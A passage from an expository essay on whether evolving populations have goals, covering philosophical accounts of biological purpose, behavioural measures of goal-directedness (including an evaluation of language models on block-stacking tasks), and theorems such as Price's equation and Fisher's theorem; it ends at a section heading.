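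This doesn't transfer the heart's purpose to the population, which has no blood of its own. Hearts spread because each one pumped blood for the animal that had it.

More awkwardly, relying on history means that a trait can have a purpose in one cell and not in another, even if a biologist who examined both could find no difference between them. The first streptomycin-resistant cells were resistant before anyone added the drug, so their resistance had no selected purpose, although it was about to save them. The same resistance did have a purpose in their descendants a few hours later.

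### Whether selection is a cause

Sober thinks of a population as an object with forces acting on it, much as gravity and friction act on a stone. The forces include selection, mutation, migration and drift (the effect of luck). In 2002, Mohan Matthen and André Ariew rejected this picture, as did Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew in a separate paper. They argued that selection is a statistical summary of what happens to individuals.

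*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* presents their argument as separating two meanings of fitness. Individual fitness concerns how one organism survives and reproduces, and has ordinary causes, such as finding food. Trait fitness is an average over all the organisms with a trait. The fast copiers' rate of 1.1 could mean that nine out of ten leave one copy and the tenth leaves two. Each of those copies has its own causes. Once we have counted all the copies, it follows by arithmetic that the fast type's share has grown, and no further force is needed to produce the change. Ariew still considers the averages indispensable, because a complete record of every life and death would not by itself explain the change in the population.

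Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg agreed in 2004 that the causes lie in the lives of individuals, but thought this made selection a causal process. One cactus may leave more seedlings than another because it copes better with drought. In their view, selection consists of such differences affecting how many offspring individuals leave, and the population changes as a result.

Roberta Millstein argued in 2006 that selection is a causal process in the population. A single organism that dies of thirst has not undergone selection, because selection needs a population whose members differ physically in ways that affect how well they reproduce. A supporter could cite the example of the fast and slow copiers. One generation raises their average copying rate by about 0.0001 when 1 per cent of them are fast, and by about 0.0024, or 24 times as much, when half are. An experimenter could produce that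 difference by changing the proportion of fast copiers, without altering how either type copies.

A defender of the statistical view would answer that changing the mix means putting in different individuals, and that the new result again follows from their separate lives. That is true, but the mix may still make a difference, just as we say that crowding causes traffic jams even though every jam consists of individual drivers braking. The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause, and all three sides would predict the same 97 generations.

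The three views credit a population with different things. On the statistical view, the population has a trend, but the causes of that trend act on its members. Bouchard and Rosenberg also place the causes at the level of the members, but they treat selection as a real causal process rather than a summary of one. Millstein's view is the only one of the three on which the population's own make-up helps determine how it changes next. This makes directed behaviour easier to attribute to the population, but it doesn't give the population a purpose, since a marble's position in a bowl also helps determine where the marble rolls. The other two views don't give the population a purpose either.

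*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* argues that the statistical view also threatens the selected-effects theory, because the theory relies on selection to cause the fit between organisms and their surroundings. It proposes basing purposes on the adaptive activity of individual organisms, which would mean that members have goals and populations don't. But even if selection is only a statistical summary, hearts are common because pumping blood kept many individual animals alive. That could be enough for a defender of the selected-effects theory, so the threat may be smaller than the paper suggests.

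### Organisms with ends and collectives without them

Many environmental philosophers think every organism has ends of its own but groups, species and ecosystems do not. A maple tree grows tall to reach the sun, and weedkiller is bad for a weed whatever gardeners want. If such ends give organisms interests, we may owe something to a tree but nothing directly to a forest. Basl argues in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* that natural selection cannot support this distinction.

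He sets two conditions for ends to matter morally. They must be objective, or independent of how we describe a thing. They must also belong to the thing itself and not reduce to the ends of something else. For example, a host feeds its parasite, but feeding the parasite is the parasite's end, not the host's.

The selected-effects theory gives purposes to parts such as hearts. Basl points out that a collection of parts with purposes does not automatically have ends of its own, or else the endocrine system would have them too. Philosophers who want to attribute ends to organisms usually say that selection acts on organisms, and that hearts evolved for what they contributed to the whole animal. To exclude collectives, they must add that selection acts *only* on organisms. Basl considers three views about what selection acts on and finds that none justifies that restriction.

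Conventionalism holds that there is no fact about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. Biologists can often describe the same change at any of these levels and choose the most convenient. A philosopher could always choose organisms, but then a tree's goals would depend on our choice of description and would not be objective.

On the second view, multi-level realism, there are facts about the level at which selection acts, and it can act at several levels at once. Basl's example is a population in which animals pair for life and are either sharers or selfish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two paired sharers leave three offspring each and two paired selfish animals leave two each, while in a mixed pair the sharer leaves one and the selfish partner four. Pairs of sharers then leave six offspring, mixed pairs five and selfish pairs four, so there is selection between pairs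 for sharing. Within mixed pairs there is selection for selfishness. If this happens in nature, selection does not act only on organisms. Biologists have reported such cases, including some from experiments.

The third view, reductionism, allows selection at only one level. In Richard Dawkins's version that level is the gene, and organisms are vehicles through which genes get copied. Groups can be vehicles too, so if being a vehicle is enough for having ends, groups can have ends as well. George Williams instead advised biologists to explain adaptations at the lowest level that the evidence allows, because higher-level explanations assume more. Basl replies that group selection assumes nothing extra where groups vary and reproduce in the right way, and that it is impossible where they don't, so no principle of simplicity is needed to reject it.

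This is a strong argument against excluding collectives in principle. It doesn't show that any particular collective has ends, and Basl thinks that whole species and ecosystems are unlikely to be units of selection. Beehives, ant colonies and some close partnerships between species are better candidates. The population of fast and slow copiers is not a candidate, since it has no rival populations. Someone could also require unity of purpose, as Okasha does, but some insect colonies would still qualify.

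### Purpose without selection

In *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich (2014) base purpose on self-maintenance instead of history. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the lungs, muscles and other organs, whose activity keeps the heart alive. The parts of an organism help maintain one another, so the organism exists partly because of what it does. Its end is to keep itself going, and each part's purpose is its contribution to that end.

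This account avoids the difficulty about the first resistant bacteria, since resistance helps keep a cell alive once the drug is present, whether or not it did so for any ancestor. It also makes the argument between Sober and Neander irrelevant to purpose, because a heart's purpose depends on what hearts do for the body now.

The account allows some collectives, as well as organisms, to have ends, and Basl notes that its defenders readily admit this. In a beehive, foragers bring food, nurses feed the larvae, and the larvae grow into the next foragers and nurses. The copiers do not maintain one another in this way, and each would be just as well maintained alone.

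Even if a population's members did depend on one another, the population would not have the goal that people usually attribute to selection. Its goal would be to maintain itself, whereas selection replaces one kind of member with another and can do so until the old arrangement is gone. If selection spread selfish partners through a population of sharers, for example, it would damage whatever the sharers had been maintaining.

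Reproduction raises a different problem for this account. A salmon that dies after spawning has not maintained itself by spawning, yet its eggs seem to have a purpose. One reply is to treat the lineage as what maintains itself, since each generation produces the next. The purpose of the eggs would then belong to the lineage. But a lineage of slow copiers maintains itself in the same way as a lineage of fast ones, so this reply gives neither the goal of taking over the population.

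## Tests and measures of goal-directed behaviour

Directed behaviour is easier to test than the other senses of having a goal, because it doesn't depend on a thing's history or on what is inside it. An observer can start the thing from a different point, or knock it off course, and see where it ends up.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and later Ernest Nagel, named the two signs of directed behaviour. Persistence is returning to course after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same end from many starting points. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship shows both. It turns back towards the ship when a current carries it sideways, and it can find the ship from many different firing positions.

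The biologist Daniel McShea explains these signs with what he calls field theory, in which a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger physical structure, the field, that guides it. The ship's noise spreads through the water, so the torpedo can steer by it wherever it goes. Young sea turtles appear to learn the Earth's magnetic field around the beach where they hatch, and as adults they use it to find their way back, often from hundreds of miles away. A turtle needs a working brain to do this, but McShea stresses that it can get its position and the direction of the beach only from the magnetic field.

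A field in this sense need not be a force, so a line of buoys leading into a harbour can count as a field. But a field must extend over an area much larger than the thing it guides, and it must change slowly compared with that thing's movements. A billiard ball that strikes another is not a field, because it acts on one ball at one spot.

McShea offers this as a claim about every known goal-directed system, not as a definition. Engineers could program every turn of a car's wheel in advance, with no outside signal to correct it, but after one skid the car would be off course for the rest of the journey. The theory also explains how an end can seem to guide what leads up to it. The magnetic field that guides the turtle is there the whole time, so the future doesn't have to act on the turtle.

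### The rail that lost flight twice

In 2023 McShea argued that evolving lineages are goal-directed too. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra in the Seychelles. The island probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, and flying only exposed them to winds that might carry them out to sea. Their descendants lost flight, then died out when the sea covered the island. After the island emerged again, rails from Madagascar recolonised it, and their descendants also lost flight.

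The birds reached the same end twice, which McShea counts as plasticity. He also sees persistence, since random variation must often have pushed them off course without stopping them. The field is the island's ecology, which surrounded the whole population and stayed free of predators long enough to change the birds.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about torpedoes. Both colonisations began with the same species on the same island, so the starting points hardly differed. Nobody saw the birds drift back towards flight and then return to flightlessness, whereas experimenters can hope to see that kind of recovery when they deliberately disturb laboratory lineages. The first flightless lineage died out and the second descended from new arrivals, so Aldabra had the same effect on rails twice, but no single flightless lineage repeated anything. Biologists know many other cases in which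 separate lineages evolved similar features in similar surroundings, and the cases that began with very different ancestors are better evidence of plasticity.

McShea doesn't count every trend as goal-directed. Suppose that the first birds were about as small as a bird can be. Later species could be larger but not much smaller, so the average size would rise as the group branched out, even if no species gained anything by being big. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because a physical limit stops birds from getting smaller. By contrast, he says that an increase in variety among animals that start out identical has no goal. Their variance starts at zero and cannot be negative, so any change will increase it, but this lower limit is mathematical rather than physical.

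The two trends would look the same on a graph, so under field theory we can't identify a goal from behaviour alone and also have to know the cause. A further complication in the bird example is that the group's average size rises even though most of its lineages have no tendency to grow. A species well above the minimum size is as likely to shrink as to grow.

The fast copiers are hard to classify. Their advantage has a physical cause, an enzyme, but once we know the two copying rates, the rise to 99 per cent follows by arithmetic. Philosophers who regard selection as a statistical summary might therefore classify the rise as mathematical under McShea's distinction. McShea classifies selection as physical, because the surroundings determine which rates the members have.

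Selection isn't necessary for a goal in McShea's sense. Copying errors in the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 replace other chemical letters, especially C, with U more often than chance would. U builds up until it harms the virus enough for selection to oppose any further increase. McShea treats the resulting balance as the end towards which the genome tends, even though mutation, not selection, drives the change. Finding directed behaviour in a lineage therefore doesn't show that selection is responsible for it.

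### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl is persistent and plastic too. To exclude such cases, Nagel required persistence and plasticity to come from an independent mechanism too complex for us to attribute its action simply to natural law. His example was the governor that keeps an engine at a steady speed. McShea replies that a governor obeys the laws of nature just as the ball does, so the requirement doesn't separate them. He accepts that the ball is goal-directed, but only slightly.

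Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, postpone defining goal-directedness and try to measure its degree. They conclude that it has at least two partly independent components, persistence and plasticity. Persistence depends on how reliably a thing returns after a disturbance, and plasticity on how its chance of finding its way to the goal changes with its distance from it. A marble in a shallow dish on a large table scores well for persistence because it rolls back after every small nudge, but badly for plasticity because it can't reach the dish from anywhere else on the table.

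Degrees of goal-directedness let us rank the marble below the turtle, but we can't use them to predict what else a goal-directed thing will do. If we know that a woman wants to get to Paris, we can infer that she will look for a bus when the trains stop running and that she will put up with a detour. We can't infer anything like this about the marble, which stays where it is if a ridge separates it from a deeper hollow, just as the lineage on the lower of two peaks stays there.

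The weak sense does support some predictions about lineages. If rails settle on another island without predators, their descendants will probably stop flying. Blocking one mutation that shrinks the wings may not prevent this, because other mutations could have the same effect. For the same reason, a doctor who blocks one route to drug resistance may not prevent it. But the predictions about rails depend on the island's ecology and no longer hold when it changes. If cats arrive, the birds' history of losing flight gives us no reason to expect them to stay flightless, or to regain flight before the cats wipe them out.

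McShea doesn't claim more than this. He says a goal-directed trend is never inevitable and may make no progress. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as internal control*, also deny that goal-directedness is enough for agency. They think an agent needs the right kind of internal hierarchical organisation, which gives it some control. So even if the rail lineage was directed towards flightlessness, we can't infer that it would have worked around an obstacle.

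### Agents and devices

Computer scientists have taken another approach, turning Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. This tests for as-if agency by checking whether assuming a goal helps an observer predict what a thing does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system that takes in information and acts. A device description is a rule that maps input directly to action, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent description specifies something to maximise and predicts that the system will usually take the available action that best does so.

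Orseau and colleagues first give agent descriptions and device descriptions equal odds. They then calculate how probable each kind makes the observed behaviour and update the odds by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. For example, if the agent descriptions together gave the behaviour a probability of one in 1,000 and the device descriptions together gave it one in 9,000, the observer should be 90 per cent confident that the thing is an agent.

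They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it responds only to its last move and whatever is in the square ahead, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. The calculation classified some paths as a device's and others as an agent's. It could still recognise an agent that switched target balloons, as long as the switches were rare.

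This gives a better reason than Nagel's for excluding the ball in the bowl. Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone. We could say it wants to reach the ground, but then we would have to explain why it follows a parabola, and we can predict the whole path from Newton's laws without assuming the stone wants anything. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. It only reacts to the current position, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

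Selection among the copiers is most like the thermostat. If a fast member copies at a rate of 1.1 and a slow one at 1.0, the fast one leaves the next copy 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4 per cent, of the time. We can describe selection as a device that produces this result, or as an agent that tries to have the fast member copied and fails 47.6 per cent of the time, but the prediction is the same. The two descriptions would give different predictions only when a far-sighted agent ought to accept a loss now for a gain later. The lineage on the lower peak is in that situation, and its failure to cross counts against the agent description.

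### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better an observer can predict a thing's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by assuming that it picks at random. A utility assigns each outcome a number representing how good that outcome would be.

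In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then goes left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The observer doesn't assume that the mouse is good at getting cheese, but considers every level of success it could have. For each level, the observer takes the most random behaviour that would produce it ("maximum entropy" means as random as possible), so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. The observer then keeps whichever of these models best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour, and compares it with a coin toss. In symbols, the score is

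max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the mouse sees) − log(1/n) ) ],

where D is a decision, n is the number of options, π′ is one of the observer's models, and E is the average over what the mouse really does. The sum covers all the decisions.

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A coin toss gives each direction a probability of a half, and the logarithm of a half is −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model gives this a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model's average logarithm is −0.72 and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn the first two scores into 0.69 and 0.19.

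The measure does not give negative scores for failure. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative, but they keep the simpler version.

The researchers tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The more often an agent moved at random, the lower it scored. Agents also scored lower when the researchers enlarged the target area, even though they still behaved optimally. An agent can reach a large target by moving in many different ways, so reaching it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to.

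### Where to put the decision

MacDermott and colleagues don't apply their measure to evolution, but the following example uses their definition. The decision is which of two members leaves the next copy, and each is equally likely to be the fitter one. The utility is 1 if the fitter member leaves the copy and 0 otherwise. If the fitter member leaves it with probability p, the best model also gives that outcome probability p, and the score in bits is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

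A process that always copies the fitter member scores 1 bit, and one that does so 75 per cent of the time scores 0.19 bits. The copiers, with rates of 1.1 and 1.0, copy the fitter member 52.4 per cent of the time and score about 0.0016 bits. An observer would need to watch about 600 of their copyings to get as much evidence as one decision by a perfect selector provides.

The scores for separate decisions add up, so this small number doesn't show that selection is weak. If half the members of a population of 10,000 are fast copiers, we could pair each of them with a slower one. Together the 5,000 pairs would score about 8 bits, out of a possible 5,000. Over enough generations, a tiny preference for fast copiers fills the population with them.

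Now suppose the decision belongs to a member. Each member drifts left or right in the liquid, and its drift does not affect which of the two leaves the next copy. Its score on the same utility is zero, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. A member that could affect the outcome would also score zero if it behaved the same way whichever of the two was fitter. So we find a little goal-directedness in this population if we attach the decision to the copying, but none if we attach it to the members.

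The score also depends on which options the member is assumed to have. Suppose that nine in ten fast copiers leave one copy and the tenth leaves two. If the member's decision is whether to leave one or two, and the utility is the number of copies, a fast copier scores 0.53 bits. But it gets this score because it leaves two copies only a tenth of the time, when a coin toss would do so half the time. A signed version of the measure would therefore give a negative score, meaning that the copier works against the supposed goal.

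A high score can mean very little, as Sober's ball-sorting toy shows. The toy lets every small ball through and stops every large one, so it scores a full bit per ball, about 600 times as much as selection among the copiers. The ball in the bowl also gets the maximum score, because it always rolls towards the middle. Both would do badly if compared with the device descriptions of Orseau and colleagues, but this measure compares them with random choice, which is much easier to beat.

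The measure also can't determine which goal the population has. The average copying rate is 1 plus a tenth of the fast type's share. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility by a constant or adding a constant to it never changes the score. So "spread the fast type" and "raise the average rate" always get the same score.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer picks. If the observer can choose the utility function freely enough, anything that acts predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. A mouse that wants something nobody thought to measure may score too low. The score can also change when the environment does. Calculating it requires trying out different behaviours in the same environment, which isn't possible for the rails of Aldabra.

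Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that a system looks goal-directed when many different starting states lead to the same final state, so that the final state no longer reveals where the system started. The laws of physics do not destroy that information, so it must have gone somewhere the observer isn't looking. She says a species seems to improve because we define it by the survivors and leave out the organisms that died.

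The copier example supports her, because the population shows plasticity only when we measure it in percentages. The percentages end up the same from almost any start, but the numbers of members don't. A population that starts with 100 fast copiers will always have ten times as many of them as one that starts with 10, and the 9,900 slow copiers stay at 9,900 throughout.

### Language models that stop measuring too soon

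A mouse that can't smell may wander at random however much it wants cheese, and the measure of MacDermott and colleagues would give it a score of zero. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it was given. The score is

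(actual result − result of random choice) / (result at full ability − result of random choice).

Suppose the task is to stack two blocks as high as possible. Random choice gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's full ability would give 18. If the model builds to 17, it scores two thirds, because it achieves 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random choice. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it uses its full ability.

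Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. One task was to build the highest tower of two blocks. In another, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this. To estimate a model's full ability, the researchers tested it on the separate steps, such as measuring a single block, and simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each step as well as it had in those tests.

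Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The usual failure was to stop measuring too soon. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

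The models' ranking by goal-directedness was roughly the same across the four tasks and differed from their ranking by results. Two of OpenAI's models were nearly perfect at building a given set of towers but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the models didn't come close to their full ability.

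Companies have since replaced all eight models, so the scores matter less now than the method. The method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones, and it covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to be brief may be pursuing brevity when it stops measuring. The method also works only for members of a population. We can test how well a model measures a block as a separate task, but we can only test how well selection separates fast copiers from slow ones by watching it select.

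### Whether any measure is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard base some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues' measure on odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it turns. They conclude that the measure can't distinguish pursuing a goal from behaving at random in such cases. A defender of the measure can accept this. The score is zero in both cases because the mouse's choice makes no difference, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that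 there isn't one.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. We could swap the cheese for an olive and see what the mouse does, but we could always describe the goal in more detail, and would then need another test. The problem is worse for the copiers, because no experiment on the population could distinguish its two possible goals.

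Another example has two mice in the grid. If each mouse acts partly on a guess about what the other will do, we can't score one without modelling the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. The copiers don't raise this problem because they ignore one another, but a wolf pack or an ant colony would.

Looking inside a system doesn't help much either, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not written into a network in any standard form. This is a weak test, because each task was only to sort points into two groups, which doesn't involve steering towards anything. A better argument comes from research they cite on mice, whose brain cells track the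 animal's progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself.

A defender can reply that a measure may be relative without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and everyone can agree on both. Likewise, once the decision, the options and the utility are fixed, anyone who calculates the measure for the copiers will get 0.0016 bits. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly answers that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Orseau and colleagues had already called their own definition of agency relative. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to people using the measures as practical tools if they are open about their assumptions.

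This reply keeps the measures usable, but it gives up on an unqualified answer to whether a population has a goal. The answer depends on whether we place the decision in the copying process or in the members that do the copying, just as a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the track. The arithmetic doesn't settle that choice. For a mouse the choice is at least obvious, since it has a brain that takes in the smell of cheese and moves its legs.

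Some researchers now combine behavioural tests with evidence about a system's internals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find a route through grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. The researchers also rotated grids, reflected them, and swapped the start and the goal, which is a good test of plasticity, and found that these changes made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

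Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's next few moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes found. This comes closer to showing that the model represents a goal than any behavioural score can, although a probe by itself shows only that the information is present. To show that the represented location of the goal guides the model, an experimenter would have to change that representation and see whether the model moves towards the new location.

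The same search inside the fast copiers would find an enzyme and its gene, neither of which changes as the fast type spreads. Only the make-up of the population records the share of fast members. At any moment it records the current share, and nothing in it represents 99 per cent.

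## Theorems on what an evolving population maximises

Average fitness rises in every generation among the fast and slow copiers. If it rose in every population under selection, there would be some reason to call higher fitness the goal of all such populations. Fisher published a theorem in 1930 that seems to imply that average fitness does always rise under selection. The theorem follows from a more general equation, which George Price published in 1972.

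### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait over one generation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it from the shares of the different types in a population. Suppose that a type has a share x of the population, a fitness f and a value z for some trait, such as height. If F is the average fitness, selection changes the type's share to x* = xf/F. Offspring may differ from their parents, so let z′ be the average value among the type's offspring. The new average of the trait is the sum of x*z′ over all the types, and subtracting the old average gives

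change in average z = Cov(f/F, z) + Σ x*(z′ − z).

The equation splits the change in the average trait into two terms. The selection term contains the covariance, Cov, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average difference between offspring and their parents.

The equation is bookkeeping, so it holds whatever causes the covariance. If the enzyme in the fast copiers comes with a blue pigment, the selection term is positive for blueness as well as for speed, even though the pigment has no effect.

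To get Fisher's theorem, take fitness itself as the trait and assume that offspring are exactly like their parents. The transmission term is then zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, so

change in average fitness = Var(f)/F.

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. For example, if half the copiers have a fitness of 1.1 and half have 1.0, the mean is 1.05. Every member is 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025 and, by the theorem, the mean rises by 0.0025/1.05, or 0.0024. Counting copies gives the same rise, since the fast type's share grows from 50 to 52.4 per cent. Mean fitness stops rising when the fittest type already present has taken over, because every member then has the same fitness.

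### Populations whose average fitness falls

Fisher's theorem fails if copying is inexact. Suppose that one in every hundred copies of a fast member is slow, and that the population starts with only fast members. There is no variance, so the selection term is zero, and average fitness falls from 1.1 to 1.099 in one generation. It keeps falling until selection offsets the copying errors, at which point 89 per cent of members are fast and the average is 1.089. A population that starts with mostly slow members rises to the same average. This is directed behaviour of a sort, but it leads to an average below the maximum of 1.1.

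The theorem also fails if a member's fitness depends on what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators leave 3 each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none.

If members meet at random and a share p of them are defectors, a cooperator leaves 3(1 − p) offspring on average and a defector leaves 5 − 4p. Defectors always leave more, so they spread. The average across the population is 3 − p − p², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects. If 1 per cent of members are defectors at the start, defectors pass half of the population in generation 9 and 99 per cent in generation 13.

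The Price equation still holds, and it splits the change in average fitness into a selection term and a transmission term. When half the members are defectors, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring each and defectors leave 3, so the average is 2.25. Selection raises the defectors' share to two thirds, which would raise the average to 2.5 if each type went on leaving as many offspring as before. The selection term is therefore +0.25. But with a smaller share of cooperators to exploit, offspring of both types are less fit than their parents were. The average falls to 1.89, which makes the transmission term −0.61.

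In a population of defectors, a member leaves one offspring if it defects and none if it cooperates. Each member is therefore doing the best it can for itself, while the population has the lowest possible average number of offspring. The goal of high fitness fits the members well, but anyone who attributes that goal to the population has to say that the population failed completely.

### Survival of the flattest

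When mutations are frequent, the type with the most offspring may not even survive. Harris describes a landscape on which fitness falls away from each peak like a bell curve. If a peak has height h and width w, mutation moves offspring a typical distance m, and members vary in d traits, then a population living on the peak multiplies in each generation by

h × [2/(2 + v + √(v² + 4v))]^(d/2), where v = m²/w².

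Suppose that members vary in two traits, with a narrow fitness peak of height 2.0 and width 1 and a broad one of height 1.5 and width 5. With small mutations (m = 0.1), the population on the narrow peak multiplies by 1.81 each generation and the one on the broad peak by 1.47. With large mutations (m = 1), the narrow peak's population multiplies by only 0.76, so it shrinks, while the broad peak's still grows, multiplying by 1.23. This happens because large mutations take most offspring off the narrow peak but leave those on the broad peak almost as fit as their parents. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

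A member at the top of the narrow peak leaves more offspring than any other member in either population, but its line dies out. Selection favours the group of related types with the higher overall growth rate, including the mutants that each type keeps producing. This growth rate is a property of a lineage, and Harris uses a similar quantity, the lineage exponent, in a model of AI programs that design their successors.

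### When evolution maximises anything at all

A population that doesn't maximise average fitness might maximise something else. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service set out exactly when it does in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (2011). They measure a type by its invasion fitness, the rate at which a few mutants of that type would multiply in the environment the current residents have created. The residents' rate is zero in the long run, because their numbers neither grow for ever nor fall to zero.

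An optimisation principle gives each type a score such that evolution always ends with the highest-scoring type available. The same scores must work for every set of available types. Otherwise, we could wait to see which type evolution ended with and then give that type the highest score. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that such a score always exists and is totally uninformative.

Gyllenberg and Service proved that, given some technical assumptions about continuity, an optimisation principle exists if and only if two conditions hold, which Metz and Geritz (2016) restate in *Frequency dependence 3.0*. First, of any two types that are not exactly matched, one can invade the other but not the reverse. If each could invade the other when rare, each would need a higher score than the other. Second, there are no rock-paper-scissors cycles. If paper invades rock, scissors invade paper and rock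 invades scissors, the score would have to rise three times and end where it began. When both conditions hold, all the types can be ranked from worst to best competitor, and a type's score only shows its place in that ranking.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, concluded that evolution optimises only when the feedback between organisms and their surroundings is particularly simple. The surroundings must affect which types can grow through a single quantity, and more of that quantity must be better for every type. Suppose three types of microbe compete only for sugar, and need 5, 4 and 3 milligrams per litre to keep up their numbers. Each type multiplies until it has eaten the sugar down to the level it needs. When the first type has reduced the sugar to 5 milligrams per litre, the second can invade, and it then leaves too little sugar for the first. The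 third type replaces the second in the same way.

Evolution in this case maximises the ability to live on little sugar and minimises the amount of sugar. Metz and colleagues proved that the two always occur together, and they call the minimised quantity a pessimisation principle. Gyllenberg and colleagues write that what remains is "the worst attainable world", with the types that can just cope with it. *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time* (2021) gives an example with predators. If predators get the same number of offspring from each prey however long they take to eat it, and the two populations settle at steady numbers, then predator evolution minimises the density of the prey. If longer meals yield more offspring, the principle may hold only for some ranges of the predators' traits.

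Evolution may also maximise a quantity that is hard to guess. Gyllenberg and colleagues analyse a model of booms and busts in which *a* is the number of offspring a type leaves when there is no crowding, and *b* measures how badly crowding hurts it. Evolution in this model maximises ln(*a*)/*b*. A type with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2 scores 0.69, so it loses to one with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, which scores 1.10.

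The prisoner's dilemma passes the test if cooperating and defecting are the only types. Defectors can invade cooperators but not the reverse, so evolution maximises a score that is just the tendency to defect. Most realistic cases don't pass. If organisms differ in many traits and affect one another through food, space and disease, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a single number captured all these effects. Gyllenberg and colleagues call optimisation principles exceptions, and attribute their frequent appearance in textbooks to a liking for easy mathematics. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) also conclude that evolution only rarely optimises, and they extend this conclusion to whole ecosystems.

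Yet biologists who assume that animals behave optimally often make good predictions. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that evolution tends to end with a type that no mutant can invade, and such a type has the highest invasion fitness in the surroundings it creates. A biologist who measures those surroundings can therefore predict the type by working out which one would do best there. The method is of little use for predicting what will happen if people change the surroundings, for example by fishing or warming the climate.

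### Grafen's maximising individuals

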